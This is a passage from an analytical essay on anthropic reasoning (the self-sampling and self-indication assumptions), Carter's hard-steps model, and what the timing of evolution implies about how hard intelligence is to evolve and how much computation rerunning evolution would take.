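Two principles are meant to make this reasoning exact. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the set of observers you compare yourself with. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things equal. People who accept SIA usually combine it with SSA, and "SIA" below means the combination.

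Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to show how the principles differ. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes alone in a numbered room. You wake in one of these rooms, knowing all this. How likely is it that the coin landed heads? How likely is it once you learn that your room is one of the first ten?

Under SSA, waking in a room is no evidence about the coin, because everyone in your reference class wakes in a room whether it lands heads or tails. The probability of heads therefore stays at 1/2. Learning that your room is one of the first ten raises this probability. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in those rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. The odds become 100 to 1 for heads, a probability of 100/101.

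Under SIA, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads, because it puts 100 times as many people in your position. Once you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, the odds become even, because ten people could be you whichever way the coin fell.

| Principle | Probability of heads before learning the room number | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50 percent | 99 percent |
| SIA | 1 percent | 50 percent |

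The room number shifts the odds by a factor of 100 under both principles. They disagree only about whether existing was already evidence.

Shulman offers an everyday parallel to SIA. A radio show tosses a coin and calls one number from the directory if it lands heads, or 100 numbers if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Nobody disputes this answer, but the parallel is imperfect because people the show doesn't call still exist and can notice that their phones are silent, unlike people God doesn't create.

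### Updating on hard and non-hard evolution

Suppose you begin with even odds between hard evolution, which produces a civilisation on one in 10^1000 planets with life, and non-hard evolution, which produces one on most of them. If the universe contains 10^1010 planets with life, hard evolution gives about 10^10 civilisations and non-hard evolution gives nearly 10^1010.

SIA weights each hypothesis by the number of observers like you that it predicts, which makes non-hard evolution about 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution. Hardly any other evidence could outweigh this. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that everything else we knew made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as likely as non-hard evolution. That would reduce the odds only to 10^976 to 1, and a follower of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't hard to evolve.

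The self-sampling assumption (SSA) leaves the odds unchanged if the reference class is members of evolved civilisations, because under either hypothesis all of them find that evolution succeeded on their planet.

That result requires a universe large enough to contain civilisations even if evolution is hard. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, estimates that the observable universe has about 10^22 stars. Even if every star had a planet with life, the chance that hard evolution would produce a single civilisation among them is only 10^22/10^1000, or 10^-978. Hard evolution then predicts that nobody exists. The odds in favour of non-hard evolution depend on both the size of the universe and the method:

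| Method | 10^1010 planets with life | 10^22 planets with life |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 10^1000 to 1 | 10^1000 to 1 |
| SSA, with members of civilisations as the reference class | even | 10^978 to 1 |
| SSA, with all animals as the reference class | 10^1000 to 1 | 10^1000 to 1 |
| Treating our existence as given | even | even |

*Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022) explains how someone who accepts SSA updates. They start with ordinary scientific probabilities for what the world is like, then treat themselves as a random sample of the observers in it. An empty universe has no observers to sample, so their own existence rules it out, just as getting a ball rules out an urn with no small balls. In the smaller universe, this removes almost all the probability that evolution is hard.

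Another option is to treat our existence as background knowledge, so that no theory gains or loses support by predicting it. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, come close to this. To test a theory against new observations, they calculate what an observer with exactly our beliefs should expect to see if the theory is true. The theory only has to give such an observer a nonzero chance of existing. One defence of this is that nobody could have observed the alternative. But it seems perverse not to count it against a theory that it gives our existence a probability of only 1 in 10^978.

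The smaller universe does much less to rule out milder kinds of hardness. Suppose human-level intelligence evolves on one in 10^15 planets with life. Neal's 10^22 planets would then contain about ten million civilisations, so SSA would leave the odds even between this hypothesis and non-hard evolution. Rerunning evolution would then take 10^15 times as much computation. The selection effect can therefore hide a serious obstacle to blind search even if we consider only the observable universe.

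### Objections to SIA

Shulman describes SIA's support for easy evolution as "almost an a priori argument", since it would overwhelm most starting probabilities almost regardless of the data. Many people object to using a count of hypothetical observers to say so confidently how often intelligence evolves, because that looks like a question for biologists and astronomers.

Bostrom made the same objection with a story about physicists, which *Anthropic reasoning intro notes on Bostrom* quotes. Two theories differ in the size of the universe, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them when a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times as likely.

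Shulman and Bostrom note that anyone who applies SIA and gives any positive probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are. This complicates the update on evolution, because hard and non-hard evolution can both produce infinitely many civilisations in an infinite universe. The ratio of 10^1000 then has no clear meaning without a rule for comparing infinities. Cosmologists call the search for such a rule the measure problem, and they haven't solved it.

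Neal defends SIA's conclusions for cases like ours. He distinguishes theories that differ on the size of the universe, as in Bostrom's story, from theories that differ only on how densely observers occur in it. He sees no clear way to settle cases of the first kind. The hypotheses that evolution is hard and that it is not hard differ only on the density of observers, and he thinks SIA gets the right answer in such cases.

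His argument supposes that intelligent beings made of plasma and magnetic fields live in every star, whether or not its planets have life. The ones in our Sun discover that an intelligent species has evolved on Earth. If such species were extremely rare, the beings would have had almost no chance of finding one orbiting their own star, so they conclude that such species are common. They then tell us their reasoning. We have the same information as they do, so it seems we should agree.

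Followers of SSA can agree with the star-beings by putting both species in one reference class. But as Neal shows, their conclusions about planets then depend on how many star-beings there are, which seems irrelevant. Followers of SSA could instead deny that the two species must agree. The star-beings would have existed even if Earth had been lifeless, so for them Earth was a random planet. The argument works only if people who share all their information must agree even when some of them could not have observed a different outcome.

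### The reference-class problem

SSA requires a choice of reference class, and that choice can reverse its answer. Shulman and Bostrom note that in the coin toss, if you compare yourself only with people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, your room number would not change your opinion of the coin.

The same problem affects evolution. Suppose that the reference class includes all animals, and that animals are about equally common under both hypotheses. The share of animals that belong to a civilisation is about 10^1000 times smaller under hard evolution. Finding that you belong to one is therefore evidence for non-hard evolution, and SSA gives the same odds as SIA. SSA leaves the odds even only if the reference class excludes creatures on planets where intelligence never evolved.

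One could exclude animals from the reference class because they can't wonder how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Neal replies that such choices have no connection to beliefs about the world and at most reflect an ethical judgement. According to Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Bostrom thinks we should accept only anthropic conclusions that are fairly robust to the choice of reference class. That test doesn't help much here, because the conclusion that intelligence is equally likely to be hard or easy to evolve isn't robust to that choice.

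Combining the two principles removes the problem. If a hypothesis implies *C* observers in the reference class, and *D* of them have seen exactly what you have seen, then SSA multiplies the hypothesis's probability by *D*/*C* and SIA multiplies it by *C*. The product is *D*, so the size of the class cancels out, provided the class includes everyone who could have seen what you have seen.

### Conditioning on all the evidence

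Neal would rather drop both principles and have you condition on everything you know, including all your memories. That means asking how probable each hypothesis makes it that someone with exactly those memories exists somewhere. Neal calls this full non-indexical conditioning, "non-indexical" because it ignores the further fact that this person is you.

Suppose each member of a civilisation has a tiny chance ε of having exactly your memories. If there are *N* such people and *N*ε is far below 1, the chance that at least one of them has your memories is about *N*ε. The hypothesis with 10^1000 times as many people therefore makes it 10^1000 times as likely that someone has your memories. SIA favours that hypothesis by the same factor, but this argument doesn't need a reference class or a special rule about existence.

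The agreement ends if the universe is large enough. If each of a brain's 10^11 neurons stores one bit, there are about 10^30,000,000,000 possible sets of memories. If the universe has vastly more people than that even when evolution is hard, someone almost certainly has your memories under either hypothesis, and Neal's method leaves the odds even. So under his proposal, as under SSA, how strongly our existence counts as evidence depends on the size of the universe, but the threshold is far higher.

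More recent proposals also try to avoid choosing between the two principles. When one theory allows several possible universes, Azhar and colleagues weight each universe by the number of observers in it who share your beliefs. They would therefore give SIA's answer to the coin toss, where a single theory covers both outcomes. But they don't favour one theory over another for implying more observers, which they consider absurd, so if hard and non-hard evolution are rival theories, the odds between them stay even.

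This avoids the presumptuous philosopher problem, but the boundary it relies on seems fragile. If a physicist proposed that a random event in the early universe had determined how hard intelligence is to evolve, the two hypotheses would become two outcomes of one theory, and the odds would jump from 1:1 to 10^1000:1.

In *Doomsday and objective chance*, Thomas (2021) starts from the rule that people should usually match their confidence to the known objective chances. He uses it to derive chance-based versions of both assumptions, and prefers the result to SIA. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that probabilities about which observer you are aren't objective enough for scientists to use in the same way as ordinary probabilities. If so, we can't use either SSA or SIA to determine whether premise 2′ is true.

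### The empty sky

SIA favours observers who see exactly what we see, and we see no sign of aliens. If intelligence were common and civilisations spread through space, one of them might have colonised Earth before humans could evolve. Something must prevent this, and Robin Hanson called that obstacle the Great Filter.

The filter could come before intelligence, for example because intelligence hardly ever evolves. It could also come afterwards, if travel between stars is practically impossible or civilisations almost always destroy themselves first. A great many civilisations can see an empty sky only if the filter is late, so SIA strongly favours a late filter. Even if you initially gave a late filter with common intelligence a probability of 0.1 percent and hard evolution the rest, SIA would make the late filter about 10^997 times as likely as hard evolution.

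Under SIA, the empty sky is therefore not a good reason to think that intelligence is hard to evolve, but it makes the support for AI less straightforward. Shulman and Bostrom report an argument by Katja Grace that advanced AI should be good at overcoming the obstacles to interstellar travel. If SIA implies that nobody overcomes them, it also counts against AI that powerful.

Even under SIA, our observations also give us reason to doubt that intelligence evolves very easily. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce a civilisation. If intelligence evolved quickly and reliably, civilisations would be more common, but fewer of them would arise so late. SIA therefore seems to favour an intermediate difficulty.

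Neal adds that SIA supports any hypothesis that increases the number of observers like us, not just the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. Life might begin on more planets, or more stars might have suitable planets. If the lack of visible alien civilisations limits how common civilisations can be, all these explanations compete with one another. An obstacle could still prevent all but one in a million planets with life from producing observers like us if life were a million times more common.

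### If we might be simulated

All this assumes that the old, empty galaxy we see is real. The simulation argument holds that, if computer simulations of brains can be conscious, an advanced civilisation might run enormous numbers of simulated people with experiences like ours. Without SIA, one can reject the conclusion that we are simulated by denying one of the argument's assumptions, but SIA can raise even a small initial probability that we are simulated to near certainty, because the hypothesis implies so many observers.

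SIA then favours the hypotheses that produce the most simulated people. On these hypotheses, intelligence evolves often enough for advanced civilisations to claim a large share of the universe's resources for computing. Beyond that point, more civilisations would add few extra people. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA would allow intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not so rare that most of those resources go unclaimed.

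This still rules out hard evolution, and it separately supports AI, because AI would make large simulated populations easier to create. But it makes premise 2′ depend on claims about consciousness and the motives of unknown civilisations. It also weakens SIA's support for very easy evolution. If one civilisation can fill a galaxy with simulations, intelligence needs to evolve only about once per galaxy, and a programmer might have to rerun evolution billions of times to produce intelligence.

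### The anthropic shadow

We could never find a catastrophe in Earth's past that had permanently ended life, because we would not be here to find it. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called these unobservable histories the anthropic shadow and argued that they make us underestimate the risk of such disasters. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas argues that the shadow is essentially irrelevant, because what we should believe depends on the evidence we have and not on what else we could have observed.

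Suppose a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. Their long lives reveal little about the diet, since the researcher would have found centenarians whether or not the diet helped. But if the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be excellent evidence for the diet. Thomas argues that survival can be informative even when only survivors can be counted, depending on how they came to our attention.

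Thomas also identifies a mistake in the calculation that seemed to support the shadow. In the example from 2010, a supervolcano has a 1/2 chance of erupting in each period, and each eruption has a 9/10 chance of killing everyone. Survivors should therefore expect to find eruptions in only one period in 11, so the true rate is 5.5 times the rate they observe. Multiplying the observed rate by 5.5 to correct for this ignores how unlikely survival is at the higher rate. The chance of surviving 100 periods is about 10^-26 at that rate, but about 2 in 10,000 if the true rate is 1 in 11. Long survival is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so the observed rate is a good estimate.

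If long survival is evidence that disasters are rare, perhaps the existence of intelligence is evidence that it evolves easily. The parallel turns out to be imperfect. Rose (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post named after Thomas's paper, started a discussion of when the shadow could be real. In one example, a planet has people in a first period and then a risk of extinction, which is either 1/2 or 1/10 with even odds. Someone in the second period asks how likely it is that the risk was 1/2. Under SIA the answer is always 36 percent, but under SSA it varies:

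| Planets facing the same risk | Reference class | Probability that the risk was 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| One | everyone | 36 percent |
| Two | everyone | 39 percent |
| Very many | everyone | 41 percent |
| Very many | only people in the second period | 50 percent |

Survival is completely uninformative only in the last case, where there are very many inhabited planets and the reference class is very specific. Crisford identified these two conditions. For disasters, the class looks contrived because it leaves out people who lived in the first period on planets whose inhabitants later died out.

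For the evolution of intelligence, both conditions are more natural. The universe may contain a vast number of planets with life, and planets where intelligence never evolved have no people to leave out. So refuting the anthropic shadow doesn't establish premise 2′. Another of Thomas's arguments carries over more directly. He imagines a Martian who watches Earth avoid disaster, and argues that people on Earth who know the same facts should draw the same conclusion. But this resembles Neal's argument about star-beings, and anyone who rejects that argument can reject this one for the same reason.

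### What the effect cannot hide

The selection effect covers only what observers needed in order to exist. Shulman and Bostrom think it might hide the improbability of a favourable Solar System, lucky early neurons, the origin of life, complex cells or even the laws of physics.

Our ancestors never needed echolocation. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 percent or on 100 percent of planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth then makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one, even under SSA with members of civilisations as the reference class. The calculation is the same as for learning your room number. If Earth had no echolocating animals, such as bats and dolphins, we could have ruled out the higher figure.

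Echolocation shows only that evolution can produce this ability fairly easily on a planet that already has whatever observers require. Animals that echolocate also have ears and nervous systems, and if observers need nervous systems, then nervous systems may have been extremely unlikely to evolve.

Our ancestors' ability to learn was probably necessary for us to exist, so under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) it is weak evidence about how easily learning evolves. Abilities that evolved separately in octopuses or crows are ordinary evidence, because we would exist whether or not those animals had become clever. The timing of events in our past can also be informative, because observers need certain steps to have happened but don't need most of them to have happened early.

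## What the timing of evolution reveals

Earth's oceans formed about 4.4 billion years ago, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet too hot for complex life in about 1.1 billion years. Intelligence therefore evolved roughly four fifths of the way through the time available. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing is evidence that intelligence hardly ever evolves, which would make premise 2′ false.

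### Carter's coincidence

Carter's argument compares how long a planet stays habitable with how long intelligence would take to evolve there, on average, if the planet stayed habitable forever. The first depends mainly on nuclear reactions in the planet's star, and the second depends on mutation and selection, so there is no obvious reason for them to be similar.

Shulman and Bostrom set out the three possibilities. If intelligence usually evolves in much less time than a planet has available, we should have appeared early. For example, if it had a constant chance of appearing and took 100 million years on average, the chance that it still hadn't appeared after 4.4 billion years would be less than 1 in 10^19. If the two times are about equal, our late arrival is unsurprising, but the match between them is a coincidence. If intelligence usually takes far longer than a planet has, nearly all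 planets never produce it, and the few that do often take a large part of the time available. Carter favoured this last possibility because it explains the timing without a coincidence.

His reasoning treats us as a random sample of evolved civilisations, as SSA does. It also depends on how long we thought intelligence might take to evolve before we looked at the evidence. Suppose the average time could be anything from a million to 10^20 years, with every factor of ten equally likely. Our late arrival nearly rules out the three factors of ten below a billion years. That leaves one between 1 and 10 billion years and ten above it, so the odds are roughly 10 to 1 that intelligence usually takes too long to evolve. If we had considered nothing above 10^11 years, the odds would be about even. The timing is good evidence that intelligence doesn't evolve quickly, but it hardly helps to distinguish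 an average of a trillion years from an average of a trillion trillion.

### Why hard steps look alike

Carter supposed that intelligence requires several hard steps in a fixed order, each of which takes much longer on average than the planet stays habitable. The origin of life might be one of these steps. If a step takes τ years on average and has the same chance of happening each year, its chance of happening within a much shorter time *t* is about *t*/τ.

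For two steps, the chance that both waits would end within *t* is about (*t*/τ₁)(*t*/τ₂) if the steps could happen in any order. They happen in the right order only half the time, so the chance is half of that. With *n* steps there are *n*! possible orders, and only one is right:

*P*(*t*) ≈ *t*^*n* / (*n*! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τ*ₙ*).

Among planets that complete every step before their habitable period *T* ends, the share that has finished by time *t* is *P*(*t*)/*P*(*T*), which equals (*t*/*T*)^*n* because the waiting times cancel out. On average, these planets finish at *nT*/(*n* + 1), with *T*/(*n* + 1) left over.

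The steps on a successful planet are spread over time like *n* darts thrown at random at a line. The darts divide the line into *n* + 1 pieces, which all have the same average length. The timing of a step therefore can't show whether it normally takes a trillion years or 10^30 years.

Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has an hour to open five locks by guessing, without remembering which guesses have failed. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so only about one person in 10,000 succeeds. Among those who do, the two easiest locks take close to their usual times. The third takes 0.20 hours on average, the fourth and fifth take 0.24 hours each, and 0.24 hours are left over. If the hardest lock normally took a million years, its average time among the successes would barely change. Someone who saw only the successes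 could therefore tell which locks were easy, but not how difficult the others were.

### How many hard steps there could be

The time left over does reveal something about the number of hard steps. Hanson calculated that if there were seven, and Earth had 1.1 billion habitable years left, only 21 percent of successful planets would have produced intelligence as early as ours did. The formula confirms this. With 4.4 billion years used out of 5.5 billion, *t*/*T* is 0.8, and 0.8^7 is 0.21. Other numbers of steps give:

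| Hard steps | Average time left over | Successes at least as early as ours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 80 percent |
| 4 | 1.1 billion years | 41 percent |
| 7 | 690 million years | 21 percent |
| 14 | 370 million years | 4 percent |
| 100 | 54 million years | 2 in 10^10 |

Shulman and Bostrom take the timing to suggest fewer than eight hard steps, but with seven steps the observed result would still occur a fifth of the time, so it is only weak evidence against seven. The probability falls below 5 percent only at 14 steps. The timing does rule out hundreds of steps, so if each stage of evolution was a hard step of this kind, luck can't have sped up every stage a little.

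Carter first proposed one or two hard steps because he expected Earth to remain habitable for about as long as it already had been. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) used a newer estimate that five sixths of the time available for life on Earth had passed, which fits four to eight steps. Carter preferred six after comparing the predicted spacing of the steps with the fossil record. The six were the origin of life, photosynthetic bacteria, cells with nuclei, sex, large animals and human intelligence.

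In Carter's model, no step is ever undone, but an asteroid could wipe out every organism that had completed one. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extend the model to include such setbacks in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*. Planets that complete all the steps tend to be ones that finished before a catastrophe, so their hard steps can be closer together than the basic model predicts. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the basic model would then underestimate the number of steps, but they expect the error to be modest.

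If disasters that undid all evolutionary progress happened once every billion years on average, a planet would be about nine times as likely to avoid them for 2.2 billion years as for 4.4 billion. But if evolution had to complete seven very unlikely steps, halving the time would make it about 128 times less likely to complete them all. Late successes would therefore still be much more common than early ones, though more frequent disasters could reverse this.

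### What this leaves for brains

The same mathematics limits how many hard steps could have occurred in any given period. If there were seven and the last produced human intelligence, the other six would be scattered at random over the preceding 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of those six occurred in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees is about 0.8 percent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that this period contained at most one hard step. There is about a 96 percent chance that the 600 million years since the first neurons contained no more than two of the other six.

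These limits apply to the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. A single step in the evolution of brains could have succeeded on only one planet in 10^1000, and the timing on that planet would look the same.

The last step, from ape to human, was quick, but whether that means it was easy depends on when the step first became possible. If it could happen only in our own lineage after the split from chimpanzees, then it happened within the first 6 million years, with 1.1 billion years still remaining. Only about 0.5 percent of successful hard steps would happen that early, so the step was probably easy. But if it could have happened in any reasonably clever animal, it may have been possible for hundreds of millions of years before it happened, and the timing would be quite consistent with a hard step.

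The other possibility is that a hard step came before complex brains existed. Shulman suggests that the common ancestor of today's intelligent animals may have had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. The selection effect could hide the rarity of such a design, or of some crucial feature of early cells.

Timing can't reveal every kind of luck. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, and that the first kind to appear fills the available habitats and prevents any other from evolving. If only one kind in a billion can develop into a human-level brain, nearly all planets reach a dead end. The history of the lucky planets contains no unusual delay that would reveal their luck. Hanson calls this a "try-once" step, because a planet gets only one attempt.

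### How rare the steps might be

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) turned Carter's argument into a statistical calculation. They chose two to four transitions and used the dates of each to estimate how long it should take on average, whereas earlier work had assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were.

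They first gave every order of magnitude of waiting time equal probability, from the time bacteria take to divide to 10^19 years. They then asked how well each set of waiting times predicted the actual dates. To correct for the selection effect, they counted only histories in which every transition finished before Earth became uninhabitable.

The dates almost rule out average waiting times much shorter than the actual ones. They don't rule out very long averages, because the probability of the observed dates levels off above zero as the average grows towards infinity. The table shows how the dates changed the probability of two hypotheses about a planet like Earth: that its chance of completing the transitions is more than 1 percent, and that it is less than 1 in 10^24.

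| Transitions | Chance above 1 percent: before and after | Chance below 1 in 10^24: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42 percent, then 2.6 percent | 6 percent, then 32 percent |
| Also cells with nuclei | 27 percent, then 0.2 percent | 16 percent, then 70 percent |
| Also sex | 18 percent, then 0.03 percent | 29 percent, then 89 percent |

These results depend heavily on the upper limit of 10^19 years, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit is arbitrary. A higher limit would make intelligence look even rarer. With three transitions, they would have to lower the limit to about 40 billion years to get even a 10 percent probability that intelligence has more than a 10 percent chance of evolving on a planet like Earth. They consider that limit unrealistically low.

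Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allow for enormous waiting times because some transitions may have needed a specific combination of many parts, which random search would take exponentially long to find. This is a serious possibility for the origin of life, since natural selection could not help before anything reproduced. It is less convincing for later transitions, because selection can preserve partial improvements. They suggest that language might have needed a specific set of gene variants that were useless separately, in which case selection would not have helped. In other accounts, however, language improved gradually.

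A new date for one of the transitions would have to be dramatically earlier to change the conclusion. Even if cells with nuclei had existed 3 billion years ago, they might still take more than a trillion years to evolve on average. Discovering that a transition had occurred twice independently would rule out extremely long waiting times for it. Accepting the self-indication assumption (SIA) would also overturn the conclusion.

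Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the model to predict that planets around red dwarfs are at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life than planets around stars like the Sun. Small red dwarfs can last a trillion years, about 200 times as long as Earth's habitable period. With four hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable for that long would be 200^4, or 1.6 billion, times as likely to produce intelligence. It would then be strange that we orbit a star like the Sun. If astronomers found that planets around red dwarfs were just as suitable, that would be evidence against either the hard steps or the assumption that we are typical observers.

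### Waiting for oxygen

Carter could think of no particular reason why intelligence would be greatly delayed if it was easy to evolve. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that the delay occurred because Earth itself had to change first, and that each major transition happened fairly readily once conditions allowed it.

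Oxygen is their main example. The atmosphere had almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, when oxygen from photosynthetic bacteria began to accumulate. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's level. Oxygen became stable near its modern level only about 400 million years ago, so people could have lived on Earth for only the last 9 percent of its history. Open fires need even more, about 88 percent of today's level. Animals and cells with nuclei need much less, but they probably could not have evolved during the first half of Earth's history.

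Many people think transitions such as the origin of complex cells were improbable because they seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues suggest three other explanations:

- Other lineages may have made the same transition and then died out. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures from bacteria about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did. Only three such species are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had died out long ago, biologists would probably believe that this had happened only once.
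- The first lineage to succeed may have filled the available habitats, leaving no room for a second. The first producers of oxygen could have outcompeted any later ones before those became efficient.
- Success may have destroyed the conditions that made it possible. Life probably began without oxygen, and then filled the atmosphere with it.

The same explanations could apply to human intelligence. Other human species, such as the Neanderthals, might have developed comparable societies if ours had not taken over.

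Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-step model. They concede that the rise of oxygen might have been unlikely, in which case the hard steps would be geological instead of biological. They suggest looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets. If it is common, neither the origin of life nor oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step. Oxygen alone wouldn't show whether brains had evolved on any of those planets.

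A transition that the environment delayed can also be a hard step. Suppose human-level intelligence became possible 400 million years ago and will remain possible for another 1.1 billion years. Even if it were extraordinarily unlikely to evolve in that time, about 27 percent of the planets where it did evolve would have had it as early as Earth did. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model in which the last transitions could not happen until oxygen and land vertebrates were present. Fast rates became more plausible, but the model still gave more than 60 percent probability to rates at which a planet has less than a 1 in 10^12 chance of evolving intelligence.

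Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that any one of the major transitions might well have been delayed until conditions were right, but he objected to this as an explanation of the overall pattern. The intervals between transitions are roughly equal to each other and to the time Earth has left. Hard steps would make all these intervals equal on average, but he thinks the match would be a remarkable coincidence if geology had set the timing.

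The even spacing is weaker evidence for the hard-step model than it looks. Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates for hard steps. The gaps between them average 840 million years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest. The model predicts that the gaps will be equal when averaged over many planets, but on any one planet they can be uneven. If the steps occurred at random, four gaps would be within a factor of three of each other only about one time in ten, so Earth's history is more regular than the model would lead us to expect. Part of the regularity may come from how people chose the candidates, since it is easy to count two great changes close together as one.

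Hanson's other objection comes from his model of expanding civilisations, which spread rapidly through space and visibly change the regions they occupy. Because we see none, he estimates that such a civilisation arises only about once per million galaxies. If no past step was hard, something else must make them that rare, such as a huge try-once step still ahead of us. Mills and colleagues leave a gap in their account by not discussing what this might be, but the gap bears on premise 2′ only if the obstacle comes before intelligence.

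### Two possible bottlenecks

Lists of hard steps often mix very different events without explaining why those events should be improbable. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation that singles out two, the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language.

The genetic code maps DNA sequences to the building blocks of proteins. A cell needs complicated molecular machinery to read the code, and the instructions for building that machinery are written in the same code. The cell therefore can't use the instructions without the machinery or rebuild the machinery without the instructions. Prokopenko and colleagues call this kind of situation an algorithmic bottleneck. It requires a set of symbols, something that interprets them, and a loop in which the symbols help specify or maintain their own interpreter.

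Prokopenko and colleagues express this with two functions. A code *C* specifies an interpreter *I* = *f*(*C*), and the interpreter helps the organism survive and reproduce the code, so *C* = *g*(*I*). Evolution has to find a pair that satisfies both equations. They argue that populations close to such a pair may easily be pushed away from it unless they approach along a narrow path. They think language posed a similar problem, because symbols have little use until others can interpret them.

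This conjecture offers a reason the transitions would be hard but does not estimate their probability. The timing fits it only moderately well. Life appeared about 400 million years after it became possible, and language arrived about 4 billion years later. If these were the only two hard steps, about 7 percent of planets where both occurred would have a gap this long between them. A long wait for oxygen would make the gap less surprising.

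If the conjecture is right, neither bottleneck would stop blind search from finding learning algorithms in animals that already had genes, because learning within a lifetime doesn't require a shared symbolic code. A programmer can also avoid the first bottleneck, because a computer already has a code and the machinery to run it. But human-level intelligence would be much harder to reach, since a population of evolving programs would have to invent language or get it from people.

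### Correcting for failed planets

If evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in 10^20, rerunning it from the beginning each time would raise Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP to about 10^61. Ege Erdil pointed out that if the obstacle is a series of hard steps, letting one simulated planet run for longer could take far less computation.

The saving comes from the formula for *P*(*t*). With *n* hard steps, the chance of success grows as *t*^*n*, so doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2^*n*. To raise a chance of 1 in 10^20 to roughly even odds, the run has to be longer by a factor of about 10^(20/*n*):

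| Hard steps | Factor by which the run must be longer | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 10^51 |
| 5 | 10^4 | 10^45 |
| 10 | 100 | 10^43 |

A longer run works better because it keeps the steps already completed, while a new planet starts from nothing. With only one hard step, there is no partial progress to keep, so a longer run has no advantage. The formula is an approximation that becomes inaccurate once success is likely. For ten equally hard steps, a full calculation gives a factor of about 210 instead of 100.

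Erdil got the figure of 10^20 from Hanson's model, which suggests that expanding civilisations begin roughly a billion light-years apart. He assumed that a cube of space that wide contains about 10^20 planets. This seems too high, because Neal's estimate of 10^22 stars in the observable universe implies only about 2 × 10^16 stars in such a cube. With one planet per star, the factor for a single hard step would fall to about 2 × 10^16, but for ten steps it would fall only from 100 to about 40. The figure also applies only to civilisations that expand. If most do not expand, intelligence is more common and the correction is smaller. If none can expand, the fact that we see no other civilisations puts no limit on how rare or common intelligence is.

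A more serious problem is the assumption that all the steps are about equally hard. Suppose there are two steps, and a planet has a 1 in 100 chance of completing one and a 1 in 10^18 chance of completing the other. The run then has to be about 10^18 times longer, rather than the 10^10 times it would be if the steps were equally hard, because the harder step takes up almost all the time. We can't tell from Earth's history whether the assumption is true, because hard steps that succeed take similar times however hard they are.

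The correction also assumes that the simulated planet can stay habitable indefinitely, that the chance of each step stays constant, and that no completed step is lost. A programmer can keep the planet habitable and save copies of the population in case a step is lost. Dead ends are harder to deal with. If the first nervous system to evolve can never develop into a human-level brain and prevents any other from replacing it, running the simulation for longer will not help. The programmer would have to restart from a point before that nervous system appeared, perhaps many times, without knowing which early design to look for.

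## Independent origins of learning and intelligence

An ability that evolved separately in several other lineages is the best available evidence that evolution did not need hidden luck to produce it, because our existence doesn't depend on what happened in those lineages. Biologists call this repetition convergent evolution.

### Why a second origin matters

Suppose that complex learning evolved on our own line, and that 30 other animal lineages also had a chance to evolve it. If it is easy to evolve, each of them had a 1 in 10 chance. If it is hard, each had a 1 in a million chance. A third possibility is that it is easy, but only for the descendants of one extraordinarily lucky early animal, and that all 31 lineages descend from it. Under SSA, with members of civilisations as the reference class, these hypotheses predict:

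| Hypothesis | Our own line has it | At least one other has it | At least three others have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 percent | 96 percent | 59 percent |
| Hard | 100 percent | 0.003 percent | 4 in 10^15 |
| Easy after a lucky ancestor | 100 percent | 96 percent | 59 percent |

Finding complex learning in ourselves does not change the odds between "easy" and "hard". Finding it in at least one other lineage favours "easy" by about 32,000 to 1, and finding it in three favours "easy" by more than 10^14 to 1. But we cannot distinguish the first hypothesis from the third this way, however many lineages we find. Repeated origins are evidence only about what evolved after the lineages split, so the strength of the evidence depends on when they split and what their common ancestor could already do.

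### Learning in single cells

The simplest kind of learning is habituation, in which an organism stops responding to a repeated stimulus. *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled pond organism, contracts when something jolts it but stops after repeated jolts.

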